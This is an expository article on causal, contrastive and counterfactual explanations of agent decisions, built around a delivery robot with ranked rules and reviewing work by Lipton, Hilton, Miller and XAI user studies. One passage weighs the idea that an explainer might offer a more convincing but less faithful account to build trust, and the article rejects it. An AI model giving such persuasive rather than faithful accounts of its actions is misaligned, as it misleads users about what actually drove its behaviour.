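# Explaining an Agent's Decisions with Causal, Contrastive and Counterfactual Answers

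## Three kinds of answer to a question about an agent's action

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve goals. Some agents follow written rules, some compute plans, and some learn their behavior through training. People who live or work with an agent have questions about what it does, especially when it does something they did not expect. The field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies how to answer these questions. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, already let users ask why it had not done something, as Miller recounts in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018).

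The answers fall into three main kinds. A causal explanation has the form "it did X because of C". A contrastive explanation contains only what made the difference between X and another outcome the questioner had in mind. A counterfactual explanation has the form "had C been different, the outcome would have been different". Even for a very simple robot, the three carry different information, although they sound like rewordings of one answer.

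### A delivery robot with two rules

Suppose a delivery robot has two rules. The charging rule sends it to the charger if its battery is below 20 percent, and the delivery rule sends it out to deliver if it has a parcel on board. When both rules apply, the robot follows only the charging rule. When neither applies, it stays where it is. Now suppose the battery is at 15 percent and there is a parcel on board, so the robot goes to the charger.

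Going to the charger is the outcome: what the agent actually did, and the thing to explain. The battery reading and the parcel on board are facts, pieces of information that the agent held when it decided. A rule is a statement in the program that fixes what follows, or what to do, when certain conditions hold. Delivering the parcel is the foil, the alternative outcome that the questioner expected. (Philosophers who follow Peter Lipton call the outcome "the fact", so their "fact and foil" means outcome and foil.)

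The causal answer is that the robot went to the charger because the battery was at 15 percent and the robot charges below 20. This answer gives the fact and the rule that triggered the action. A complete list of causes would be much longer. It would include the ranking of the rules, since the robot would have driven off with the parcel if the ranking had been reversed, as well as the working motors and the electrician who installed the charger. People rarely expect the whole list, according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences.

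The causal answer doesn't explain why the parcel wasn't delivered. Perhaps the robot never registered the parcel, or somebody switched the delivery rule off. The contrastive answer is that the robot went to the charger rather than delivering the parcel because the low battery triggered the charging rule, and charging outranks delivery. This answer has to include the ranking, which the causal answer could leave out. With some other foils, the ranking is unnecessary. If the questioner expected the robot to stay where it was, the low battery is the whole answer. If the questioner saw the robot deliver a parcel yesterday with the battery at 60 percent and asks why today was different, the ranking doesn't help because it was the same on both days. Miller calls this last kind of question "congruent" because it compares two things that both happened, and uses "alternative" for a comparison with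 something that did not happen.

The counterfactual answer is that the robot would have delivered the parcel if the battery had been at 20 percent or more with the parcel still on board. This gives the questioner a change that would have led to the delivery, but it leaves out the ranking of the robot's rules. The same counterfactual would be true of a second robot that has no ranking and whose delivery rule is "deliver if a parcel is on board and the battery is at least 20 percent". The contrastive answer is true only of the first robot.

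In larger rule sets the answers can differ more. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, built a generator of counterfactual explanations for smart homes and offices, which run on ranked rules much like the robot's. They gave 17 people pairs of answers, each pair about one puzzling event. In one pair, the causal answer was that the lights were at 70 percent because only one person was in the room, and the counterfactual answer was that they would be at 100 percent if a device were connected to the projector. Neither answer can be inferred from the other. In another pair, the causal answer was only that no rule had fired, which explains very little, whereas the counterfactual answer identified the meeting that was keeping a speaker off.

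The participants had no strong overall preference. They rated the wording of causal answers well above that of counterfactual ones (means of 4.24 and 2.94) but rated their content about equally (3.53 and 3.65). They tended to prefer causal answers under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change the situation. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study had 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts.

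Causal explanations implicitly involve counterfactual reasoning, as *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) notes. Calling the low battery a cause suggests that things would have gone differently without it. Still, listeners seem to process causal and counterfactual statements differently. *Features of Explainability* (2022) cites eye-tracking data in which people looked at a single image when they heard a causal statement and at several when they heard a counterfactual one.

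### The foil and the changed condition

Writers on explanation use "counterfactual" for both a hypothetical outcome and a hypothetical cause, which creates much confusion. Delivering the parcel and having a battery at 20 percent are both contrary to what happened, but the first is a different outcome and the second a different cause. Miller calls the hypothetical outcome the "foil" and reserves "counterfactual" for the hypothetical case in which the cause is absent, noting that some authors call the foil the counterfactual case.

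*Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) and Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, both warn that people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. For example, when Merhout and Inclezan (2026) consider why a vehicle drove down road A in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, they call its not driving down road A the "counterfactual".

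The mix-up can produce a true but useless answer. If the robot has its battery at 15 percent and no parcel on board, someone might ask why it did not deliver. With the battery at 80 percent, the outcome would have been different, but the robot would have stayed where it was instead of delivering. The foil, delivery, requires both a fuller battery and a parcel. Trapp and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a counterfactual explanation as the minimal change under which one specific foil would have occurred. They also distinguish the ways in which a foil can fail to occur. Sometimes the wanted rule applied but a higher-ranked rule pre-empted it, as when the battery is low and the parcel is on board. Sometimes a blocking rule applied and the wanted rule did not, as when the battery is low and there is no parcel, and then both conditions have to change.

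Buçinca and colleagues point out that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outcomes. If the robot could only charge or deliver, any change that stopped it charging would make it deliver. The same is true of a decision to approve or refuse a loan. Such yes-or-no decisions are a standard case in machine learning, which is probably one reason the two terms became confused there.

The sentence "had the robot delivered, its battery might have run flat on the way" is easy to mistake for a counterfactual explanation. The speaker assumes the foil and considers what would have followed. Merhout and Inclezan build their explanations this way. Such an explanation can give a good reason for having a charging rule, but it doesn't identify which fact would have had to be different for the robot to deliver.

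### Questions and the answers they call for

"Why did you not deliver?" is a question about the past, but "What would you do if the battery were at 15 percent and there were no parcel?" need not be. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, a study of agents programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, Winikoff (2026) distinguishes contrastive questions from counterfactual ones. A contrastive question asks why the agent did something, with an alternative for reference, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about something the agent did not do.

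The two questions require different information. To answer the why-not question, someone must know what the robot's facts were that morning. The current battery reading doesn't help, since by noon the battery may be at 90 percent. The what-if question can be answered from the rules and the supposed situation alone, so a person can ask it before the robot has ever moved. Its answer also differs in type, since it is an action, "go to the charger", with no reason attached.

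*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, that grades transparency for users on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3 a robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?". The paper's example for level 4 is a person asking a care robot what it would do if she fell down. The user levels are not cumulative, so a robot may have the level 4 function without the level 3 one.

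In a what-if question, the questioner names a changed condition and wants to know the outcome. A how-to question is the reverse, because the questioner names the outcome and wants to know what condition would produce it. *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020), which compiles a bank of questions that users might ask about AI products, adds a variant called "how to still be this", in which the user wants to know how much could change without changing the result. For example, the robot would still be at the charger with its battery at any level below 20 percent, whether or not it was carrying a parcel.

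| Question | Example for the delivery robot | Kind of answer | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What? | What did it do? | A report, with no causes | It went to the charger with a parcel on board |
| Why? | Why did it go to the charger? | Causal | The battery was below 20 percent |
| Why not? | Why did it not deliver? | Contrastive | The low battery triggered the charging rule, which outranks delivery |
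| What if? | What would it do at 15 percent with no parcel? | A prediction from the rules | Go to the charger |
| How to? | What would have got the parcel delivered? | Counterfactual | A battery at 20 percent or more |
| How does it work? | How does it choose what to do? | A description of the whole system | Both rules and their ranking |

The "why" and "why not" rows overlap more than the table shows, since a plain "why" often implies a "rather than". Authors also sort the questions differently. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) treats "why-not" and "contrastive" as two names for one type of explanation. Miller groups what-if questions with questions about how an event came about, while Liao and colleagues group them with how-to questions.

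In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 participants videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions that they would want to put to the robot. The largest category, 21.4 percent, concerned details of what the robot had done. Why-questions made up 9.8 percent, and 28 percent of those contained an explicit contrast. Questions about potential problems, mostly what-ifs, made up only 6.1 percent, but participants rated them the most important for a robot to be able to answer, at 4.01 on a scale of 1 to 5. Why-questions had the second-lowest rating, 3.58. These ratings may understate the importance of why-questions, because the scenarios contained few failures and people tend to ask why when something has surprised them.

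### One decision, one run or the whole system

The explanations so far of that morning's trip all concern one decision. Machine learning researchers usually call such an explanation "local", and one that covers the entire model "global". The delivery robot's global explanation consists of two rules and a ranking, and anyone who knows these and the facts of that morning can derive all three answers.

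That quickly stops working as systems grow. Merhout and Inclezan explain an agent that draws up hospital rosters under twenty policies, eighteen of them about the preferences of particular nurses. One nurse, Zelda, always gets the day shift because she prefers it and the scheduler could grant this without breaking any policy. A reader given the full list of policies would have to search for that reason. Conversely, a reader could get any number of answers about Zelda's roster without learning how the scheduler treats everyone else. The two needs also tend to arise at different times. Liao and colleagues interviewed design practitioners at IBM, who expected people to ask about a system's data and output mostly when starting to use it, and less often in daily use.

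An explanation can also cover a run, which is broader than a single decision but narrower than the whole system. If the parcel arrives three hours late, the reason may be spread over a detour, a wait at the charger and a second failed attempt, each sensible by itself. This is normal for agents built on large language models, which work through long sequences of observations, reasoning steps and calls to software tools. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that explanations of these agents should cover the whole sequence that led to success or failure, whereas older methods explain a single prediction. These explanations draw on a trace, a record of the information the agent had and what it chose at each step. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) turns a trace into a step-by-step report and a short narrative for the end user.

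### Who is asking

Different people have different questions about the same trip to the charger. A user who runs the robot wants to know what to do next. One practitioner interviewed by Liao and colleagues described a tool that predicts late shipments, whose user can do nothing about a delay caused by weather but may be able to fix a small problem with a phone call. For users like these, a counterfactual answer is useful if it concerns something they can change.

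The customer waiting for the parcel is affected by the decision but has no access to the battery, so the answer "Had the battery been fuller" is true but of no practical use to them. They may care more about whether the delay was justified and when the parcel will come. Bystanders may need even less explanation. In the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, transparency for the general public begins with requiring a robot to identify itself as a machine.

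A developer asking whether the ranking was a mistake needs the whole rule set as well as the trace. An accident investigator needs a record made at the time. At level 2 of the draft standard, the robot logs its sensor inputs, user commands and movements with the date and time. At level 3 it also logs its high-level decisions, and at level 4 the reasons for them. From a level 2 log of that morning, an investigator could establish that the robot drove to the charger with its battery at 15 percent and a parcel on board, but would have to infer that a ranking of rules was responsible.

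Within a group, people's questions also vary with experience. Wachowiak and colleagues found that people with little experience of robots asked about the details of what the robot did in 23.3 percent of their questions, compared with 15.7 percent for more experienced people. The more experienced people asked more about potential problems and how the robot decides.

An answer of the right kind may still not help the person who receives it. Winikoff found no clear benefit from giving people explanations of an agent's behaviour, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Buçinca and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who received explanations along with an AI's advice followed it even when it was wrong. An explanation's usefulness therefore has to be measured with the people who will use it, on the task they have to do.

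## What people want to know when they ask why

The philosopher van Fraassen (1980) argued in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, so a theory of explanation first requires a theory of why-questions. A list of true causes can therefore fail as an explanation if it doesn't answer the question that was asked. Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The two views fit together, because the causal history contains everything a true answer could mention, and the question determines which part of it the asker needs.

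### The unspoken "rather than"

The psychologist Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argued that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". People compare what happened with a case in which it did not happen, treat what the two cases share as background, and cite the difference as "the" explanation. Hilton's example is the American decision to drop an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945. If the question means "rather than defeat Japan by conventional means", the usual answer is that advancing from island to island would have cost hundreds of thousands of lives. If it means "rather than bomb North Korea in 1951", the answer might be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from its enemy's allies. The state of war was necessary for the bombing, but it explains neither choice because both cases in each comparison share it.

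Miller uses a more everyday question: "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" Suppose the answer is that she was hot. This is a good answer if the asker expected her to leave the door closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either. In the second case, a useful answer would explain why she chose the door, perhaps because the air conditioning was broken. If the asker wondered why she opened the door rather than the window, the answer might be that the window sticks. If they wondered why she, rather than Michael, opened it, the answer might be that she was sitting closer. All these answers can be true at once, and the question alone is not enough to tell which one the asker wants.

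Slightly rewording a question can change its foil. Hilton describes experiments by Ann McGill on a familiar bias, the tendency to explain a roommate's choice of chemistry by something about the roommate, but one's own choice by something about chemistry. When McGill asked "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", the difference shrank greatly. At least part of the apparent bias was a difference in foils, since one question compares the student with other students and the other compares chemistry with other subjects. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), the asker's interests also help fix the alternatives, as part of the context that determines both what the question means and what counts as a good answer.

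### Lipton's Difference Condition

The same cause can explain an event to one person and not to another. During a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, resolves the apparent disagreement by giving each a foil, which is a case to compare the famine with. The farmer compares this year with other years, and the official compares India with other countries.

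The rule Lipton draws from such cases is called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history that led to Q not happening. Suppose Smith has paresis, a paralysis that untreated syphilis can cause, and Jones does not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he has paresis and Jones does not. If both had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but doesn't explain the difference between them.

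Lipton arrived at this rule by rejecting two others. The first was to explain P and then show that P ruled out Q, but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from falling ill too. The second, from Lewis, was to name a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened. By this test, Monash University's invitation explains why Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford, but his wish to be near friends does not, because he had friends in both places. If Oxford had invited him too, Monash's invitation would no longer explain his choice. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would fail the Difference Condition, because Oxford's invitation would be its counterpart.

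The delivery robot, with its battery at 15 percent and a parcel on board, is like Lewis if he had received two invitations. The low battery triggered the charging rule and the parcel triggered the delivery rule, so citing a triggered rule does not explain why the robot did one rather than the other. The contrastive answer must also include the ranking.

Explaining a difference usually takes fewer causes than explaining an event. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. A complete explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would cover all these features, but an explanation of why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" only needs to mention that the animal has six legs. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". The comparison holds fixed everything the two cases share, so one difference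 can be enough to bring about the outcome, and the asker doesn't need to know all the shared conditions.

Contrastive explanations are shorter than complete ones, and they can also be more useful for finding a fault. If a car is emitting black smoke, a complete explanation includes many causes of the car's normal running, and a mechanic who removed one of those might just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to lead the mechanic to the fault.

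Lipton acknowledges that he has no general account of what makes two events counterparts, or of how to apply the rule when two histories differ in several ways at once. The rule also works less well when there is only one history to examine. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature stayed the same. Many why-not questions about an agent are like this, because the asker compares what it did with something that never happened.

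In such cases the asker has to consider how the past would have differed if the outcome had been different, and there is often no definite answer. If the robot had not gone to the charger that morning, the reason might have been a fuller battery, a reversed ranking or a dead motor. Naming a foil narrows the possibilities. If the robot had delivered instead, its motor must have been working, but the difference could still have been in the battery or the ranking. Comparing that morning with the previous day's delivery leaves only the battery, because the ranking was the same on both days. Lipton thinks this is one of the main reasons people ask contrastive questions.

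### Questions without a foil

According to Miller, most writers in this tradition hold that all why-questions are contrastive, even when the asker does not mention a foil. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They recognise three kinds of contrast: between two properties of one thing, between two things, and between one thing at two times. They also recognise "plain-fact" questions, which are about an outcome alone. They argue that people ask these out of curiosity, to find out how something fits into the world, and that a good answer follows the causal chain without gaps.

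*Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (Weber and Van Bouwel, 2009) illustrates different kinds of why-question with an example in which John has stolen a bike and Peter a CD player. We can ask why John stole a bike rather than something else, why he stole something rather than nothing, or simply why he stole a bike. We can also ask why both men stole something. This last question is about a similarity, so it would be a mistake to look for a difference between them.

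A defender of the contrastive view can reply that the plain question has a default foil, which is John's not stealing a bike. But Lipton showed that explaining an outcome against its bare negation amounts to giving all its causes. The reply therefore keeps the claim that every question has a foil but loses what made foils attractive, which is that they keep explanations short. The philosopher Gijsbers concludes that the two camps have nothing substantial left to disagree about once the relation between the two sorts of explanation is clear, because every explanation people actually give covers only a limited set of contrasts. This seems logically right, but in practice someone who wants one discrepancy cleared up still wants something different from someone who wants to learn how the robot works.

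Psychological evidence supports both sides. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg) cites a study by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon in which people learned to sort items into categories. Participants' explanations of why an item belonged to one category implicitly referred to another, and this foil affected how well they learned. On the other hand, Liquin and Lombrozo (2020) found that people's curiosity about an explanation depends not only on whether the event matches their beliefs but also on how much they expect the explanation to improve their understanding. A person can therefore want an explanation of something that did not surprise them.

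A foil can also narrow a person's view too much. An explanation of why Alex ate the cake may compare Alex with other people or the cake with other foods. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, 340 adults looked for noisy patterns that predicted an outcome. The best predictions required more than one kind of pattern, but participants who committed to a single contrast were worse at discovering the other kinds. Someone trying to predict an agent could likewise get good answers to one sort of question and leave much of its behaviour unexplored.

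Contrastive questions serve different purposes. Weber and Van Bouwel use the example of Belgium, where 61 percent of people aged 15 to 64 had work in 2006. Someone who expected the European average of 64.4 percent wants to know which cause they overlooked. Someone who compares the figure with the European Union's target of 70 percent, or with the 74.3 percent in the Netherlands, wants to know what could raise it. The second person needs an answer that names something people can change. In another example, heavy rain falls on two cities, but only one has a cholera outbreak, because the other has built a sewage system since the last outbreak. The rain helped to cause the outbreak, but the lack of sewers is the cause the city can do something about.

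### How people choose one cause from many

Even with a foil, several differences often remain, and people tend to mention only one or two. John Stuart Mill thought this habit capricious, but Hilton thinks it is fairly orderly. Hilton's example is a train crash that would not have happened if the train had been slower or lighter, or if a rail had not been bent. If trains of that weight regularly pass at that speed, people call the bent rail the cause and treat the speed and weight as mere conditions. They compare the crash with the normal case and pick out what was abnormal.

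Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, tested this idea in two experiments. Hilton's later review describes two of the events participants had to explain. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. Almost everyone else trips over Linda, she trips over almost everyone else, and Ralph has almost always tripped over her before. In the other, Sally buys something in a supermarket. Almost everyone else does so there, she does so in almost every other supermarket, and she has almost always done so in this one. The information has the same form in both cases, but participants explained the events differently. They attributed the tripping to something special about Ralph and about Linda, but found nothing special about Sally, the supermarket or the occasion. Participants apparently filled the gaps in the information with what they knew about dancing and shopping.

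In later experiments, Hilton separated the truth of an explanation from its relevance. Participants were told that a watch broke when a hammer hit it, and the blow seemed a good explanation. When they learned that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they rated the explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but believed it just as much. Other watches survive the test, so a fault in the glass had become the interesting cause. In a second case, a worker blamed his lung cancer on his factory, where the cancer rate was nine times that of comparable industries. When participants learned that he smoked heavily and that lung cancer ran in his family, this time they also became less convinced that the factory was responsible. People may therefore be dissatisfied with an explanation because they doubt it, or only because they consider it too obvious to mention.

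People also favour goals over the conditions that make an action possible. In a study by John Leddo, Robert Abelson and Paget Gross, participants were asked why John stopped at a restaurant. They thought his hunger was more likely to be part of the explanation than the money in his pocket. They also rated hunger and money together as a more likely explanation than money alone, although a conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts. Hilton interprets the ratings as reflecting relevance as well as probability. In a follow-up, he and a colleague found that people considered the money more informative and relevant once they knew that John was hungry.

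People also prefer explanations that are simple and causes that can be controlled. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports six experiments on how people choose between competing causes. Participants preferred to attribute symptoms to a disease that medication can treat over one with no known treatment. Simplicity had a stronger effect, since they chose a simple explanation without a controllable cause over a complex explanation with one. The preference for simplicity was weaker for counterfactual explanations. Preferring simplicity is somewhat justified, because each additional cause may be false. But the existence of a treatment is not evidence that a patient has the disease, so preferring controllable causes can mislead people.

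Why-questions can also compare what a person did with what they should have done according to norms, the rules about what someone may, must or must not do. A broken norm then stands out much as the bent rail does. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard's *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* derives the effects of norms on causal judgements from a formal account of conversation, in which explanations answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this account, the influence of norms need not be a separate bias.

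### Fitting the answer to the listener

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed four maxims for cooperative conversation, and Hilton treats them as limits on what an explainer should say. The maxims require an utterance to be true or reasonably likely to be true (quality), informative (quantity), relevant (relation), and clear (manner).

Hilton applies the maxims to newspaper reports on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. "Because it was launched in cold weather" is true, but its relevance is unclear to anyone who does not know that rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets and that cold stiffens rubber. Someone who already knows about the cold learns more from an answer about the seals. The term "O-ring" does not help someone who has never heard it. Quality also applies to the mechanism an answer implies, so blaming the cold is correct only if the implied mechanism is the failure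 of the seals. Investigators first considered cold weather because ice might have punctured the shuttle's skin, then dropped that hypothesis, and later returned to the cold because of the seals.

The maxims can conflict. "Something about the booster rocket" was very probably true but too vague to be useful. As *The New York Times* narrowed it down, each version was more informative but also more likely to turn out false. Hilton and his colleagues therefore divide explaining into two stages, first looking for the account most likely to be true and then tailoring it to the question. The explainer would cite the faulty seals if asked about the shuttle's design, and the weather if asked about the decision to launch.

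*Attribution in Conversational Context* reports experiments in which people explained the same event differently depending on what they believed the person asking already knew. People who closely monitor the impression they make on others were no more likely than anyone else to adapt their explanations, and if anything less likely, contrary to some earlier predictions.

An explanation tuned to what the asker wants to know can mislead anyone who uses it to decide what to repair. Cold weather explains why Challenger exploded on its last launch and not on earlier ones, when the seals had the same design, but the seals still needed redesigning. Similarly, a user who hears that the robot skipped a delivery because its battery was low has a good answer, but a developer should not conclude from it that the robot's rules are ranked correctly.

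### Imagining the outcome without the cause

People often judge whether one event caused another by imagining what would have happened without the first. In a study that Miller describes, Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues observed this by tracking participants' eyes as they watched two balls collide. After the collision, one ball went through a gate, just missed it or missed it by a long way. The participants' eyes followed the path that this ball would have taken without the collision. The screen didn't show that path, so they must have been working it out. Gerstenberg and colleagues later modelled this ability as an approximate physics simulation that people can run in their heads with one event removed.

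The simple test, "would it have happened anyway?", does not always identify the cause. Weber and Van Bouwel take an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later, yet her throw is plainly the cause. The same problem arises when an agent has two rules that recommend the same action. Removing the condition that triggered the action does not change what the agent does, because the second rule still recommends it.

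People's causal and counterfactual thoughts can also focus on different factors. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) cites a finding by David Mandel and Darrin Lehman about a car crash. When people explained why the crash happened, they tended to name a strong cause associated with crashes, such as a drunk driver. When they imagined how it might not have happened, they tended to change a background condition that could have prevented it, such as the victim's route home.

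Hilton reports evidence that seems to conflict with this. In work by Gary Wells and Igor Gavanski, the conditions people were most likely to undo in imagination were also those they were most likely to call causes. The two findings are compatible if people pick the same condition for both whenever it is both a strong cause and easy to imagine otherwise. In the crash, the answers differ because the drunk driver is the strong cause, while the victim's route is easy to imagine otherwise. An explanation system that offers the easiest change as "the reason" for an outcome could therefore misplace responsibility, particularly since counterfactuals can amplify or deflect blame, as Celar and Byrne note.

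Causal and counterfactual statements seem to make people think differently even when their content is the same. Ruth Byrne proposes that "Because I had extra time, I got high marks" initially brings one possibility to mind, extra time with high marks. "If I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" brings two to mind from the start: the imagined one and the real one, in which there was no extra time and the marks were not high. This account fits the eye-tracking results mentioned earlier, in which listeners looked at one image for a causal statement and several for a counterfactual. It also fits the finding that people draw more inferences from counterfactuals than from factual statements.

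Counterfactual explanations take more effort because people must hold two possibilities in mind, which may be why people in diary studies spontaneously produced fewer of them than causal explanations. Their additional information does not guarantee better understanding. In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people rated counterfactual explanations of an app's decisions as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions no better with them.

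### Reasons for deliberate action

The philosopher Daniel Dennett says "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?" In his example, which Miller repeats, planets and ball bearings are both round, but only the ball bearings are round for a purpose, because somebody designed them that way. Explaining why a planet is round requires physics.

When people explain deliberate human action, they mostly answer the second question. The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Miller draws on, found that they cite the person's reasons, which are beliefs, desires and valuings (likes and dislikes). Elizabeth may have opened the door because she thought it was cooler outside, wanted fresh air or hated stuffy rooms. If she had stumbled against the door and knocked it open, people would give an ordinary cause instead. Malle also distinguishes two motives for asking why. People want to make sense of something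 that does not fit what they know, and they want to manage their relations with others, for instance by changing an impression or influencing what someone does next.

Maartje de Graaf and Malle argue that people will expect the same kind of explanation from artificial agents, because they attribute human-like traits to them. People may expect this even from an agent that has no reasons to report. The delivery robot, for example, has only two rules and a ranking, and nothing in its program represents the aim of not running flat. The person who wrote the charging rule had that aim. "It wanted to avoid running flat" sounds like a natural explanation of the robot's trip to the charger, but it is what Miller calls a justification, which shows why a decision was good without necessarily describing how it came about. The same sentence could be literally accurate for an agent whose program does contain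 goals and beliefs.

### From human explanations to machine explanations

Miller draws four findings from this literature for designers of AI systems. People ask why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), they select a few causes in a biased way, and they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They also explain socially, sharing knowledge based on what they think the other person believes. He concludes that a causal chain extracted from a system and displayed is not itself an explanation, although a person might use it to construct one.

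He begins his argument for building these findings into machines by objecting that researchers in explainable AI mostly relied on their own intuitions about good explanations. The people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what helps someone who does not. This is a sound reason to study users, whatever the results. The further claim that machines should explain as people do needs more support, and some of the four findings support it better than others.

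The case for foils is the strongest because it does not depend on human habits alone. If someone asks why the robot did not deliver and hears only why it was able to reach the charger, the answer explains the wrong difference, which would be a defect even for a listener with no cognitive biases. Foils are difficult to use in practice because, as Miller recognises, people often leave them out of their questions.

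Copying how people select causes is more problematic, because it requires deciding which of their preferences to copy, and some, such as the preference for controllable causes, have little to do with truth. Choosing the abnormal cause also depends on a shared sense of what is normal. Hilton and Slugoski's participants knew what usually happens in supermarkets, but a new user of a scheduling agent may not know what it usually does, so a cause that seems abnormal to its developer may mean nothing to the user.

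Miller argues that a statistical generalisation does not satisfy people unless a causal explanation comes with it. This needs qualifying for decisions, because an agent can act on a probability. If a delivery robot takes the longer road because it calculates a 40 percent chance that the shorter one is blocked, that estimate is part of what caused the choice, and leaving it out would make the explanation less accurate. Even the imaginary program in Miller's paper gives a statistic when a user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, replying that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had the label "spider".

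People explain themselves partly to persuade, and they often use counterfactuals to excuse their own poor performance. Miller accepts that the explainer and the listener may want different things, and suggests that when the aim is to build trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better. This is hard to reconcile with being faithful, which means reporting what actually produced the action. A person deciding whether to rely on the robot tomorrow needs to know about the battery and the ranking, even if "the road was busy" would sound more convincing.

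## Working out which alternative the questioner has in mind

A contrastive answer needs a foil, and people usually leave it out of their questions. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied, "because that's where the money is". Besch and Gerstenberg use this exchange to show how a true answer can miss the question. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them. A system can have the user supply the foil, or it can guess. Guessing saves the user effort but sometimes produces the wrong foil.

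### Asking the user

The simplest method is to ask users what they expected instead. Besch and Gerstenberg think that chatbots may need people to state the foil explicitly. A question's wording can leave it unclear what the person wants. When two people independently sorted 96 of the household-robot questions that Wachowiak and colleagues had collected, they put 79 percent in the same category. One person asked whether the robot wasn't afraid that a plate would fall off the edge of the counter. The person may have wanted the robot's assessment, or may have been hinting that it should move the plate. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest also asking people for an example of an answer that would satisfy them, which could reveal the foil as well.

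Some users have no foil to give and may only want to explore what else the agent could have done. Others may resent the extra step. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to choose an exercise for a fictional person before an AI explained why its own choice was better. These participants felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil before deciding. This finding is only partly relevant to a puzzled user, who already has an expectation and doesn't have to make a decision that the system then criticises.

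### Offering a question template

A template lets the user fill in the foil without phrasing the whole question. For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed 15 people videos of three computer-generated plans and collected 168 questions about them. They turned the contrastive questions into seven templates, three of which concern timing. The examples here apply the templates to the delivery robot.

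| Template | Example | Foil | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan include this action? | Why did you go to the charger? | The plan without it | 75 |
| Why this action rather than that one? | Why did you charge rather than deliver? | The other action | 35 |
| Why does the plan leave out this action? | Why did you not deliver? | The plan with it | 17 |
| Why this order? | Why did you charge before delivering? | The reverse order | 10 |
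| Why at this time? (three templates) | Why did you not deliver before noon? | Another time | 14 |
| Not contrastive, or out of scope | How does the planner work? | None | 17 |

The 75 questions in the top row are weak evidence about which alternative people had in mind. Someone who asks "Why did you go to the charger?" may be thinking of a delivery as the alternative, but because they don't say so, the question fits the template whose foil is not going.

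A completed template gives the planner a precise question. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (2019) describes an interface that guides users to the constraints that match their question, because translating ordinary language into a formal question was still a major research problem. Language models have made that translation easier, but they cannot translate a foil that the user never stated. Templates also require the user and the planner to use the same terms. A customer who doesn't know that a trip to the charger appears in the program as "dock" can't select it from a menu.

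### Inferring the foil from the situation

According to Miller, people are good at inferring foils from language and tone. Stressing "you" in "Why did you open the door?" suggests a comparison with other people. Miller also draws on Lipton's point that a sensible foil has a history similar to the outcome's, so similar histories may help to identify the foil.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested how people work out which alternative a questioner has in mind. They gave 200 people 15 short stories. In one, Frank wants cooler air, and Sally opens the window although the air conditioning would work better. One group read "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three alternatives the questioner meant. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The first group's choices correlated most strongly with judgements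 of what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58).

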